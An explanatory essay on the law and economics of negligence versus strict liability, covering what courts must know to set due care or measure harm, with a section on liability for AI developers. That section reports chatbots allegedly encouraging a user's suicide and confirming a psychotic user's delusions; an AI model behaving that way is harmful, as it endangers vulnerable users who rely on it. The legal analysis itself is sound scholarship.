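# What negligence and strict liability require an adjudicator to know, in court and in the oversight of AI

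## The two rules and the claim about what each requires

The law of accident liability determines when someone who causes harm must pay for it. When a driver knocks down a cyclist or a factory poisons a well, the victim bears the loss unless a court shifts it to the party whose activity caused it. The adjudicator, usually a judge or a jury, makes that decision. The injurer is the party that may have to pay. The term doesn't imply fault, so a surgeon whose patient dies during an operation is an injurer even if she did everything right. A liable injurer pays damages, which in the simplest case equal the harm.

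Courts work mainly with two rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court demands. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If a firm's blasting cracks a neighbour's wall, the firm pays under strict liability even if nobody could have laid the charge better, but under negligence it pays only if it failed to take a precaution that the court thinks it owed. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability mainly confined to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Schäfer and Müller-Langer (2008), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, report that strict liability prevailed in most common-law countries before the nineteenth century, that negligence then displaced it, and that strict liability has become more common again since the twentieth,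 for instance in cases about defective products.

Economists who study these rules ask what each one leads people to do, and mostly leave aside whether the victim deserves compensation. An injurer who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so a liability rule works a little like a price on carelessness. This work has led to the claim that a court needs to know much less to apply strict liability than to apply negligence. A small model shows why.

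### The accident model

Care is the money or effort, x, that the injurer puts into making harm less likely. An accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Expected harm is the probability times the harm, p(x)h, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 counts as 100, the average loss if the same risk recurred many times. In the model, the social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, and the level of care that does this is called optimal care, written x*.

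Optimal care is usually not the safest care available. Suppose a building firm has to swing a steel beam over a neighbour's glass roof, and a dropped beam would do 1,000 of damage. If the firm spends nothing on care, the chance of an accident is 10%. Spending 20 to check the cables lowers the chance to 6%. Spending 50 to check the cables and rig a second line lowers it to 2%. Spending 100 to do both and post a crew to watch the lift lowers it to 1%.

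Raising spending on care from nothing to 20 removes 40 of expected harm, and raising it from 20 to 50 removes another 40, so each step removes more harm than it costs. Adding the watching crew halves the remaining risk, but it is a waste because it costs another 50 and removes only 10 of expected harm. Optimal care is therefore 50, where care and expected harm total 70. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) makes the same point with a similar table, in which moderate care has a lower total cost than high care, although high care prevents more accidents.

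The table gives these figures and the firm's own average cost, which is care plus expected damages, under each rule. In the negligence column, the court's standard, called due care, is assumed to be 50.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's bill, strict liability | Firm's bill, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
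| 20 | 6% | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 2% | 20 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 110 | 110 | 100 |

Without liability, the firm would pay only for its care, so it would take none, and society would bear a cost of 100 when 70 was possible.

Under strict liability the firm pays for its care and for every broken roof, so its bill equals the total cost to society at every level of care. The level that costs the firm least is therefore also the best for society, and the firm spends 50. This reasoning holds for any numbers, because an injurer that faces a cost of x + p(x)h and wants to spend as little as possible will choose x*, which is by definition the level of care that minimizes that sum.

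Under negligence, the firm will not spend more than 50, because 50 already frees it from liability. It will not spend less either, because below the standard it pays for the harm as well as its care. Its total cost is then x + p(x)h, which is greater than x* + p(x*)h. That amount is at least x*, the total cost to an injurer that complies. In the example the three amounts are 80, 70 and 50, so the firm again spends 50.

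So both rules produce the same care if the court sets the standard at the right level. They differ in who bears the remaining harm. At a care level of 50, a beam still falls twice in a hundred lifts, for an average loss of 20 per lift. The firm bears that loss under strict liability and the neighbour does under negligence. Because a firm under negligence doesn't pay that 20, it also has too little reason to lift fewer beams. Economists call how often a firm lifts beams its activity level.

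### What the court has to know

Shavell shows that the two rules lead to the same level of care, then compares what they require of courts. Under strict liability, he writes, "the courts need only to observe the harm h". Under negligence, they must calculate optimal care x* and observe both the injurer's actual care x and the harm h.

In the example, a strict-liability court needs to know only that a new roof costs 1,000. Its award will give the firm the right incentive even if the court has no idea how likely beams are to fall or whether a second line is worth rigging, because the firm does that arithmetic in its own interest. A negligence court needs the same 1,000, but it also has to find out whether the firm checked the cables and whether it rigged the second line before the lift. It also has to fill in the first two columns of the table since, as Shavell puts it in the 2002 text, calculating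 due care requires knowing what different levels of care cost and how well they work.

These are different kinds of knowledge. The court can inspect the broken roof, and it can learn something about the firm's precautions from receipts or the crew's memories. But three of the four rows in the table describe lifts that did not take place, so the court has to estimate the chance of an accident at those levels of care. The best-known legal shorthand for this estimate is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to avert. A court deciding negligence also has to assess the harm twice, once to set the award and once, as expected before the accident, to work out how much care was worth taking.

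The missing knowledge affects injurers' behaviour as well as the court's workload. Care has many parts, and a court cannot always establish all of them. In Shavell's example, a court can often establish a driver's speed but usually not the driver's habit of glancing in the mirror. If a court cannot establish some part of care, it cannot include that part in the due care standard, so negligence gives injurers no reason to take it. Strict liability does, because neglecting that part raises the chance of having to pay. Suppose the crane operator can lower the risk further by pausing whenever the wind picks up, but the pauses are not recorded. A firm that pays for every broken roof will want its operator to pause, while a firm that escapes liability by checking the cables and rigging the second line gains nothing from the pauses.

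"Only observe the harm" slightly understates what a strict-liability court must do. Shavell wrote in 2002 that the court must *determine the magnitude* of the loss, which sounds like more work than observing it. Schäfer and Müller-Langer add that the court must establish that the injurer's activity caused the harm. A negligence court must also do both whenever it finds an injurer liable, so what strict liability requires is still only part of what negligence requires.

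The claim does not settle which rule costs more to run, because it concerns a single case and the number of cases also differs. Shavell points out that if due care is optimal and everybody meets it, courts never find anyone liable under negligence, while under strict liability they still order payment for accidents that careful injurers cause. For a hundred lifts at a care level of 50, that means two awards under strict liability and none under negligence. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, an entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, therefore expects more cases under strict liability and more expensive ones under negligence, and leaves open which effect is larger. Schäfer and Müller-Langer add that the winner is easier to predict under strict liability, so more parties should settle without a trial. Under negligence, somebody still has to do the court's awkward calculation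 even when nobody sues, because the firm can meet a standard of 50 only if somebody has worked out that it is 50 and the firm can tell.

Shavell himself adds a more serious qualification to the claim, for accidents in which victims can take care too. The model so far covers what economists call unilateral accidents, where only the injurer can affect the risk. A neighbour with a glass roof is close to that case, but a cyclist can reduce the risk by looking where she is going. If courts always compensated her in full for damage to her bicycle, she would have no financial reason to do so, though she would still want to avoid injury. Strict liability in such cases therefore usually comes with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who took less than her own due care recovers nothing. To apply that defence, the court has to set a standard of care for the victim.

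To set the victim's standard of care, a court must again consider the injurer's optimal care. In another of the 2002 examples, the harm is 100, care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2, and the chance of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. The victim's care reduces expected harm by 3 if the injurer is careless and by 4 if the injurer is careful, so it is worth its cost of 2 in both cases. If it cost 3.5, it would be worthwhile only if the injurer also took care, and a court could not determine what the victim owed without first working out what the injurer owed. Shavell concludes that when both rules include the defence, the main advantage strict liability still has for the court is that it need not observe how much care the injurer actually took. This advantage is real but much smaller than the claim alone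 suggests, and anyone who cites the claim for accidents between two active parties ought to include this qualification.

### Where the claim comes from

The result that strict liability and negligence both lead injurers to take optimal care is older than the remark about courts. Shavell credits it to Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). Schäfer and Müller-Langer credit Brown with the now standard idea that the probability of an accident depends on the care of both parties. Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner had brought economic reasoning to accident law in the years just before, mostly without formal models.

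Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, found that the two rules differ in their effect on the activity level. He assumes, for ease of exposition, that courts can tell without difficulty whether a party took due care, and he sets aside the costs of running the legal system. Towards the end, he asks why courts do not include the activity level in the standard of care. He answers that they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and that this would probably take far more knowledge than judging care in the ordinary sense.

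Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) then drew the research together. The 2002 text of the same title bases its incentives chapter on the second chapter of that book, and it compares the two rules by what courts need to know to apply them. The 2005 survey puts the comparison into the symbols used above, and the 2008 dictionary entry repeats it almost unchanged. All three make the comparison in a few sentences. Shavell presents it as following from how the two rules are defined, and as a matter of definition it is hard to dispute, but he gives no evidence about how courts cope in practice.

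### What the model takes for granted

Whether the consequence matters in practice depends on the model's assumptions, several of which leave out things a court would need to know. For example, the model has one injurer, whose activity alone causes the harm. Shavell notes in the 2008 entry that if a firm has polluted an area and some residents develop cancer, the firm should pay only for the cancers it caused. A court cannot identify those cancers just by counting the cases.

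The model also assumes that every victim sues and that the injurer can pay in full. If some victims never sue, or if the harm exceeds the injurer's assets, an injurer under strict liability expects to pay less than the full harm and takes too little care, even if the court measures the harm perfectly in every case it hears. Courts can raise awards to make up for the missing suits, but to do so they need to know how many victims didn't sue.

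Another assumption, and perhaps the most important, is that the injurer knows p(x). In the example, someone has to discover that a second line cuts the risk from 6% to 2%, and under strict liability that task falls to the building firm. If the firm has the figures wrong, it will choose the wrong level of care, even though the court still awards exactly 1,000 for each broken roof.

A further simplification is that injurers are risk-neutral, meaning that a 10% chance of paying 1,000 troubles them exactly as much as a certain bill of 100. Another is that the court observes care without error, sets due care at the optimal level and awards the true harm. Mistakes in the standard or the award change what injurers do, and the effect differs between the two rules.

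An overseer who must score, approve or penalise what an AI system does is in a position much like a court's. The overseer can judge whether an output was acceptable given what anyone could have known when the system produced it, which resembles a finding about care, or can wait and judge what the output led to, which resembles measuring harm. Harm is the easier of the two for Shavell's courts to know, but it may not be for the overseer.

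## What a court must know to find negligence

In Shavell's comparison, a negligence court has to work out the optimal level of care, which requires several findings. For the firm that swings a steel beam over a glass roof, the court would have to know which precautions the firm could have taken, what each would have cost this particular firm, how far each would have lowered the chance of a fall, how much damage a fall could have done as things looked before the lift, and what the firm actually did. The worked example states all of these facts, which someone would have to establish in a lawsuit.

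### The parts of optimal care

A court can weigh only the precautions that somebody has thought of. If nobody in the courtroom knows that a crew can rig a second line, the lowest total cost in the table is 80, at a spending of 20, and the court will excuse a firm that only checked its cables. This problem is greatest when the injurer could have found the precaution only through research. Shavell gives the case of a drug company that had a chance to develop a substitute without a harmful side effect. To judge the company, a court must decide whether the probability and value of success justified the cost of the research at the time. The court may never learn that the chance existed, and the company has some reason to keep the court from learning of it, because early research would leave evidence that could later be used against the company.

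The court must also know how burdensome each precaution is. Invoices show some of this burden, but much care consists of time and attention, and the injurer, who knows the burden best, gains by exaggerating it.

The chance of an accident under each precaution is usually even harder to establish, and the firm's own history isn't enough to establish it. A firm that lifts twenty beams a year and rigs a second line every time has about a two in three chance of getting through the year without an accident. If it only checks the cables, the chance is about three in ten. So a court can learn little from a year without accidents about which precaution the firm took, and not much more from one fallen beam. It needs records from many firms, or an engineer's opinion.

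The court also has to estimate the harm that could be expected before the accident, which can differ from the damages. Suppose one falling beam in ten also injures a passer-by, for a loss of 50,000. The average fall then does 6,000 of harm, and the watching crew, which was not worth its cost before, prevents 60 of expected harm for 50. Optimal care now includes the crew, even if the beam in the case broke only glass and the damages are 1,000. A court can also overestimate the harm. *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a Harvard teaching essay, gives the example of chimney sparks that have a 1% chance of setting a neighbour's roof on fire, for a loss of $10,000. A court that looked only at the burnt roof would think the owner careless for refusing to spend $9,999 on prevention, although the expected loss was $100.

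The court must also decide how much the injurer should have foreseen. Grady (1983), in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence*, points out that any figure for expected harm assumes a given amount of information, and that courts use what they call reasonable foresight. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, describes an early example, Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks (1856), in which a fire hydrant system failed during an exceptional frost and flooded a house. The system was new, and the company hadn't realised that it needed to clear ice from the plugs in such weather. A jury found for the householder, but the appeal judges set the verdict aside because nobody had enough experience of such systems in extreme cold to foresee the failure. The judges had to reconstruct what people knew before the flood, and hindsight makes that harder.

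The court must then establish what the injurer did. Some care, like the crane operator's pauses in the wind, leaves no record, so a court may not believe an injurer who did take it. Shavell imagines a physician who listened carefully to a patient's heart after exercise but can't convince a court that he did. An electrocardiogram would have given him a record to show. Care also varies from moment to moment. A driver who is attentive all year may sneeze and crash, and courts ordinarily judge the driving at the time of the accident.

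A court needs all of these findings, because an error in one can move the optimum. If the second line lowers the chance of a fall from 6% to 2%, but the court believes the drop is only to 4%, the line seems to save 20, which is less than its cost of 30. The court then sets the standard at 20 instead of 50, even though every other figure is right.

### Injurers with different costs

The table describes only one firm. A neighbouring firm with an older crane might have to pay 55 for the second line instead of 30. Adding the line would bring its spending on care to 75 and its total cost to 95, so its best choice is to only check the cables, for a total cost of 80. A court that wanted optimal care from both firms would need two tables, and in principle one for every injurer.

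Courts mostly don't try to find out how much care a particular defendant could manage. In Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), as Grady recounts, a man stacked his hay in a way that made it likely to catch fire and ignored his neighbour's warnings. The hay caught fire and burned down the neighbour's cottages. The man argued that he should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. The court held him to the caution of a prudent man anyway, so it didn't need to know how much caution he was capable of.

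A single standard can lead injurers to take too much or too little care when their costs differ from those of the imagined prudent man. Suppose the court requires everybody to check cables and use a second line. The firm with the old crane can comply for 75, or it can spend 20 on cable checks alone and pay 60 for the roofs it breaks. It complies, and the total cost to society is 95, including the damage that still occurs, when 80 was possible. If the second line cost this firm 70, complying would cost 90, so the firm would break the standard, pay for the roofs and still take its optimal care. Another firm could post the watching crew for only 5 and ought to, but won't because the standard doesn't require it. Schäfer and Müller-Langer work through the same kinds of outcome with other figures. They conclude that under strict liability every injurer chooses its own optimal care, and the court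 doesn't need to know anyone's costs.

Some proposals would bring negligence closer to that result. Courts already expect more of experts than of laypeople, which takes one table for each group. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, would go much further and use data about each person's skill and riskiness to set a standard for that person. This would remove much of the waste, but somebody would have to collect the information that courts can ignore under a single standard. Schäfer and Müller-Langer describe a proposal by Miceli in which the court sets the standard at the level that suits the injurer with the lowest cost of care, and makes anyone who falls short pay only for the harm that the missing care would have prevented. Everybody then has a reason to choose the level of care that is optimal for them, and the court needs one table instead of hundreds. But the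 court must work out which harms the missing care would have prevented, and that can be just as hard.

The injurer may not know its own type either. *Tailoring Negligence Standards to Accident Records* (Guerra and Hlobil, 2015) models injurers who differ in how likely they are to cause an accident, when neither the injurer nor the authority that sets the standard can observe the difference. The paper examines how standards should respond to each injurer's past accidents. An accident record is a poor measure of care, as the twenty-lift firm illustrates, but a court can at least observe it.

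Courts may also be right to ignore most of these differences. Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, study two people who work towards a common goal, each of whom knows only their own cost of effort. The planner who sets the rules knows both costs exactly, without having to investigate, but still sets one standard for many different people because it helps them coordinate and avoid wasted effort. The planner lowers the standard for the least able and never raises it for anyone. If real accidents work like this, a court could do without some of the knowledge that optimal care seems to require. The model fits drivers at a junction, who need to predict each other, better than it fits the crane, because the neighbour under the glass roof has nothing to coordinate.

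### Whether courts need the optimum at all

A practising lawyer might object that courts don't draw up such a table. They decide whether the defendant should have done some particular thing, and if that's all they do, they need to know far less than the model implies.

The best-known American opinion on the subject supports the lawyer. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), the tug *Carroll* removed one of the lines that held a group of barges to a Manhattan pier. The remaining lines broke, and the barges drifted downriver and sank. Nobody was on board, and the evidence indicated that a bargee, the man in charge of a barge, could have saved them. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge company was at fault for leaving the barge empty. He wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of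 adequate precautions (B), and that the company was at fault if B was less than P times L. According to Harvard's summary, he then noted the strong winds, busy harbour and valuable cargo, and concluded that the risk outweighed the burden.

Hand assigned no numbers to B, P or L, and he considered one precaution, having a man on board. Weil reads the formula the same way in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, treating B as the burden of the precaution that the defendant did not take.

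Schäfer and Müller-Langer note that it is unclear whether Hand meant the total costs and benefits of all precautions or those of one more step, and they assume the latter. Harvard's essay illustrates the difference with fireproof paint. One coat costs $30 and cuts the expected loss from sparks from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. The two coats together look worthwhile, since $60 of paint removes $100 of expected loss, but the second coat costs $20 more than it saves. A court that wants optimal care therefore has to compare the cost of each step with what that step adds, which is called the marginal version of the formula.

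Grady developed the lawyer's objection into a theory. In the economists' model, the court compares actual care with optimal care. Grady argued that this comparison matches the decisions of real courts less well than his own rule does, and that under uncertainty it doesn't reliably lead to the lowest cost either. In practice, a plaintiff accuses the defendant of failing to take a particular step, such as keeping a bargee on board. This step is the untaken precaution, and the court has to decide only whether it was worth its cost. The plaintiff may offer several untaken precautions as alternative theories. A plaintiff who names none will usually lose, and Grady's later article lists this failure among the grounds on which American judges end a case in the defendant's favour.

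In the beam example, the court needs much less information than the full table contains. If the firm only checked its cables, the neighbour's lawyer will argue that it should have rigged a second line. The court needs to know that the line would have cost 30 and reduced expected harm by 40. It doesn't need the rows for no care and for the watching crew, or to know that 50 is the optimum. A lawyer who argues that the firm should have added both a second line and a crew will lose, because together they cost 80 and reduce expected harm by only 50. The test also gives the right result in the paint example, where an owner who applied one coat is not liable because the second was not worth its price.

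Courts can reach the optimum this way without looking for it, and without any single court knowing the whole table. Suppose the first building firm that a neighbour sues took no care at all, and the court rules that it should have checked the cables, because spending 20 would have reduced the expected harm by 40. Other firms read the judgment and check their cables. In the next case the plaintiff argues that the firm should have added the second line, and the court agrees, because spending 30 would have removed another 40. In the third case the plaintiff argues for a watching crew and loses, because 50 is too much to pay to remove 10. The standard settles at 50, the combined cost of the first two precautions.

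Ott and Schäfer (1997), in *Negligence as untaken precaution, limited information, and efficient standard formation*, connected the untaken-precaution test with this gradual growth of good standards. Schäfer and Müller-Langer, who cite that article, explain that courts learn about costs from the companies that appear before them, and that less informed companies then learn from the resulting precedents and legal commentaries. They add the condition that optimal care must not vary much between firms in the industry. Otherwise a firm like the one with the old crane would learn a standard that does not suit it.

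The court must also decide whether the untaken precaution would have prevented the accident it is hearing about. A firm that only checks its cables drops six beams in a hundred lifts, and with a second line it would drop two. Four of the six accidents were therefore avoidable, and the court has to decide whether this was one of them. Grady describes a simpler rule, in which a negligent injurer pays for all the harm that follows. When everybody is certain of the facts, both rules give the firm enough reason to rig the line. Its expected cost is 50 with the line, and without it 80 if the firm pays for every fall or 60 if it pays only for avoidable ones. The simpler rule requires less of the court, but it makes the firm pay for accidents that due care would not have stopped. Grady adds that a serious lapse makes the causal question easier, because the more the omission raised the risk, the less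 separate proof a court needs that it caused the harm.

The objection is largely right. In one lawsuit the court needs only two rows of the table, and the plaintiff chooses which. It still needs a cost, two probabilities, an estimate of the harm and knowledge of what the firm did, so its job is much harder than pricing a roof. The lighter test also establishes less, because a finding that the firm was not negligent means only that this plaintiff named no worthwhile precaution, and the firm may have neglected a better one that nobody mentioned.

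### Precautions that work only together

The case-by-case method above worked because each added step of care was worth no more than the one before, as economists usually assume. If the next step isn't worth taking, no later step is either, so a court can safely look only one step ahead. Some precautions are different. Half a fence around a pit keeps out almost nobody, so nearly all the benefit comes from completing it.

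Suppose the building firm can buy a load sensor for 30 and an automatic brake for 30. Either device alone lowers the chance of a fall from 10% to 9%, because the crew seldom reacts to the sensor in time and the brake seldom engages at the right time without the sensor. Together they lower it to 1%. Each device costs 30 and removes only 10 of expected harm by itself, so neither is worth buying alone, but the pair costs 60 and removes 90, so buying both is worthwhile.

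A firm that bought neither the sensor nor the brake wins the case if the plaintiff's lawyer names only one of them. If a firm has already bought the sensor, the brake costs 30 and reduces expected harm by 80, so the court finds that firm negligent for not buying the brake. The firm that took one precaution is therefore liable while the firm that took neither is not, and the standard of care stays at zero over a series of such cases.

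Brown's 1973 article distinguishes a court that knows the effects of every level of care from one that knows only what would have happened if the parties had taken a little more care. The second court needs far less information, but it can miss a larger increase in care that would have been worthwhile.

Grady's plaintiff can avoid this problem by naming the sensor and the brake as one precaution. But then somebody has to know that the two belong together, and the untaken-precaution test seemed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary. Ten separate safety measures have 1,023 possible combinations. In practice the accident narrows the search, because a beam that slipped under too much load suggests sensors and brakes, and an engineer will know which devices people normally install together. The search is hardest with new technology, because nobody yet has that experience.

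### What courts use in place of knowledge

Courts can also decide with little or no weighing of costs and risks, most obviously by relying on custom. A court that can't tell whether a second line is worth its cost can find out whether other builders use one, on the assumption that people in the trade have already weighed the cost against the risk. That assumption is fair when the trade deals directly with the people it might hurt, since customers will pay for safety they can see. It is weak for the neighbour under the glass roof, who buys nothing from the builder. Hand refused to treat custom as decisive in The T.J. Hooper (1932), where tugs without working radios missed storm warnings that could have saved their barges. Few tugs had radios supplied by their owners, but he held the owners at fault anyway, because a whole trade may lag in adopting a precaution. American courts have traditionally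 given custom more weight in medical cases, where jurors are least able to judge the alternatives.

A statute can also supply the standard. In Martin v. Herzog (1920), a New York case about a collision at night, a buggy was travelling without the lights required by law. Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the unexcused omission was negligence in itself. The court didn't have to compare the price of a lamp with the risk of a collision, since the legislature had already done so. The court still had to find that the missing lights contributed to the crash. Statutes usually set a minimum, so an injurer who obeyed one may still have been careless in a way the legislature didn't consider.

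*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", can let a court find negligence when the victim can't find out what the injurer did. In the English case Byrne v. Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, who had no way of knowing what had happened inside. The court let him succeed without that evidence because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, sets out two modern American versions of the doctrine. Under one, the victim must show that the thing that hurt her was under the defendant's exclusive control. The other, more flexible version requires an accident of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

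A court can infer negligence from an accident without knowing what the crew did, but it has to know, or assume, how common carelessness is and how much more dangerous it makes a lift. Suppose that one lift in five is done with no care, at a 10% chance of dropping the beam, and the rest are done with optimal care, at a 2% chance. In a thousand lifts, the careless crews drop twenty beams and the careful crews drop sixteen, so it is more likely than not, at about 56%, that a careless crew dropped a fallen beam. If only one lift in ten is careless, the figure falls to 36% and the inference fails, although the accident looks the same. The court can rely on everyday experience for barrels, but there is no such experience with most new technologies.

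Rules about proof decide who loses when the knowledge is missing. In common-law countries a plaintiff has to show that negligence is more likely than not, while several civil-law countries start by requiring full proof, as Schäfer and Müller-Langer report. Courts in those civil-law countries often relax the requirement when the defendant holds the evidence, and may reverse the burden so that the injurer has to prove its own care. Reversing the burden makes sense for the building firm, because the firm has the receipts for the second line and the neighbour doesn't. It doesn't help with questions that neither side can answer, such as how often beams fall from a new type of crane. In those cases the reversal makes the firm pay, much as strict liability would.

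### Malfunctioning AI systems

Two recent sets of rules, one proposed and one enacted, apply these devices to AI, where the developer usually knows far more than the victim. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main source of liability for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and AI agents, but he accepts that a lack of care will be hard to prove. Developers hold most of the expertise, and many outside specialists used to work for them, have friends there, own shares in them, or depend on them for access to the models. An injured person may therefore struggle to find anyone able and willing to testify.

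Ramakrishnan's remedy is a malfunction doctrine adapted from product liability law. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic user's delusions about his family. If the victim's side showed that the model had behaved in this clearly flawed way, the case could go to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence about its testing or safeguards. A judge might go further and make the developer prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety. He thinks the exclusive-control version of *res ipsa loquitur* would be of little use here, since control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

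He justifies the inference by arguing that such behaviour strongly suggests that the developer either omitted a test that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. As with the beams, the strength of the inference depends on how often a careful developer's model would do the same thing. A model that holds many millions of conversations may produce one terrible exchange even after thorough testing, so a single case is weak evidence of carelessness, and the rate of such cases is much better. The developer is most likely to know that rate, which favours the stronger form of the doctrine, in which the developer has to produce its records.

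When plaintiffs must prove carelessness, they search for internal documents, and the public learns how a company handles risk. Ramakrishnan admits that a plaintiff who can win by pointing to the malfunction has less reason to search. Lando, in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule*, likewise argues that an advantage of negligence is that it gives victims a reason to bring forward information about the injurer. Ramakrishnan expects many plaintiffs to search anyway, because evidence of serious wrongdoing raises the damages. He cites the suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. The family alleges that a chatbot made by OpenAI encouraged him, and the complaint includes detailed allegations that the company rushed the model to market over the objections of its safety staff.

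The European Union has gone further with a new law on defective products. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

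Several provisions deal with missing knowledge. Once the victim has made a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the victim shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a victim who shows that a defect is likely can also benefit from a presumption, which may also cover causation. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

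Even under a rule that people often call strict, the court has to decide how much safety the public could expect from a chatbot, so it needs to know more than the size of the harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have created presumptions about fault in AI cases, affecting negligence claims directly. It dropped the proposal in 2025 and left proof of fault to the law of each member state.

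## What a court must know to measure harm

In Shavell's account, a court applying strict liability needs to determine only the size of the harm. A glazier can estimate the cost of repairing the broken glass roof, but harm is the difference between how the victim is now and how she would have been without the injurer's activity, and a court can inspect only how she is now.

### Harm compared with what

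To measure harm, a court compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which economists call the baseline. The baseline is easy to establish when a firm's beam falls through a neighbour's sound roof, because nobody doubts that the roof would otherwise have lasted the day. It is harder to establish if the roof was already cracked, because the court must then know whether the neighbour planned to replace it. If she would have spent 1,000 on a new roof the following year anyway, the accident has cost her closer to a year's interest on 1,000 than the full 1,000.

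Shavell gives an example in which a factory's pollution peels the paint on nearby houses, and repainting costs the owners $100,000. Strong sun also peels the paint, which costs them another $80,000. The factory could fit a smoke scrubber that removes the pollution, which is worthwhile if it costs less than $100,000. If a court can't tell the two kinds of peeling apart and charges the factory for both, the factory has a reason to spend up to $180,000 on the scrubber. If no scrubber exists, the factory may shut down rather than pay $180,000, even if its production is worth $150,000 and does only $100,000 of harm.

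Mistakes like this matter less under negligence. If the scrubber costs $30,000, a negligence court needs to know only that it would prevent more than $30,000 of damage, and the factory will fit it whether it would owe $100,000 or $180,000 for leaving it out. Shavell concludes that if courts set due care correctly, injurers will take it whether or not they have to pay for harm they didn't cause. Under strict liability the factory has no standard to meet and decides how much to spend on precautions based on the damages it expects to pay, so the court has to get those damages right. A strict-liability court therefore has fewer things to find out than a negligence court, but it must measure the harm the factory caused more exactly.

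### Who caused it

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the injurer's act. The acts of several parties can meet that test at once. In Guille v. Swan, an 1822 New York case, a balloonist came down in a vegetable garden, and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the crop. The balloonist had to pay, but the vegetables would also have survived if the crowd had stayed away or the gardener had planted them somewhere else.

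A court can't tell from the damage alone which party should bear the loss. The economist Ronald Coase made this point in 1960, and Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, explains it with a rancher whose cattle wander onto a neighbouring farm and damage the crop. The damage happens only because the rancher keeps cattle that may wander and the farmer plants next door. If the rancher pays for it, he has a reason to build a fence or keep fewer cattle, but the farmer has no reason to move the crop or plant something else. If the farmer bears the loss, these incentives are reversed.

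Collisions between cars are harder still, because each car would be undamaged if the other had not been on the road. Under literal strict liability, each driver would pay for the damage to the other's car. If a careless driver in an expensive car pulled out in front of a careful driver in an old one, the careful driver would pay for the damage to the expensive car and be paid only for the damage to the old one. Sykes thinks strict liability for highway collisions is absurd unless each driver can use the other's carelessness as a defence, and in that case the court has to investigate how carefully both of them drove.

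Courts usually have a settled answer to Coase's question, which they take from property law rather than from the harm. They treat the cattle as the intruders because the cattle were on the farmer's land. But sometimes there is no settled answer. In January 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, at a rail yard in the Chicago suburbs. About three thousand people had to leave their homes, and the railway that owned the yard spent just under $1 million on the cleanup. It sued the manufacturer, American Cyanamid. The district judge thought a residential area was the wrong place for such a cargo and held the company strictly liable. On appeal, Judge Richard Posner agreed about the leak and its cost, but suggested that the area might be the wrong place for houses. He compared living there to building a home between the runways at O'Hare, Chicago's main airport.

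### Several possible causes

Sometimes a court knows that one of several firms caused the harm but not which one. Under the traditional approach, as Shavell describes it, a defendant pays in full if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the loss, and otherwise pays nothing. If many firms sell the same drug, a firm with 20% of the market never pays because it never reaches the threshold, while a firm with 60% pays for every injury, including those its rivals caused.

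In cases about the drug DES, which many companies made, some American courts have instead divided the loss by market share. A firm with 20% of the market pays a fifth of every loss. Over many cases, this adds up to the same amount as paying in full for the fifth of the injuries it caused, so the firm has the right incentive to take care, and no court has to match an injury to a firm.

Market share is the right measure of each firm's liability only if the products are equally dangerous. If two products each have half the market and one is twice as risky, its maker should pay two thirds of the losses. The court therefore has to compare the chance of injury from each product, although Shavell claimed that strict liability leaves such estimates to the firms. Shavell adds that dividing losses this way could make litigation much more expensive, since victims can then sue anyone who might have caused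 the harm.

### Pain, death and lost chances

A new roof has a market price, but pain, grief and a family portrait do not. If damages leave such losses out, injurers have too little reason to prevent them. Chiang points out in *The Information-Forcing Dilemma in Damages Law* that victims can often prove clearly that they suffered a loss but not what it was worth. A court that insists on proof of value will award nothing for a loss it knows is real, while a court that accepts a guess gives victims less reason to look for evidence.

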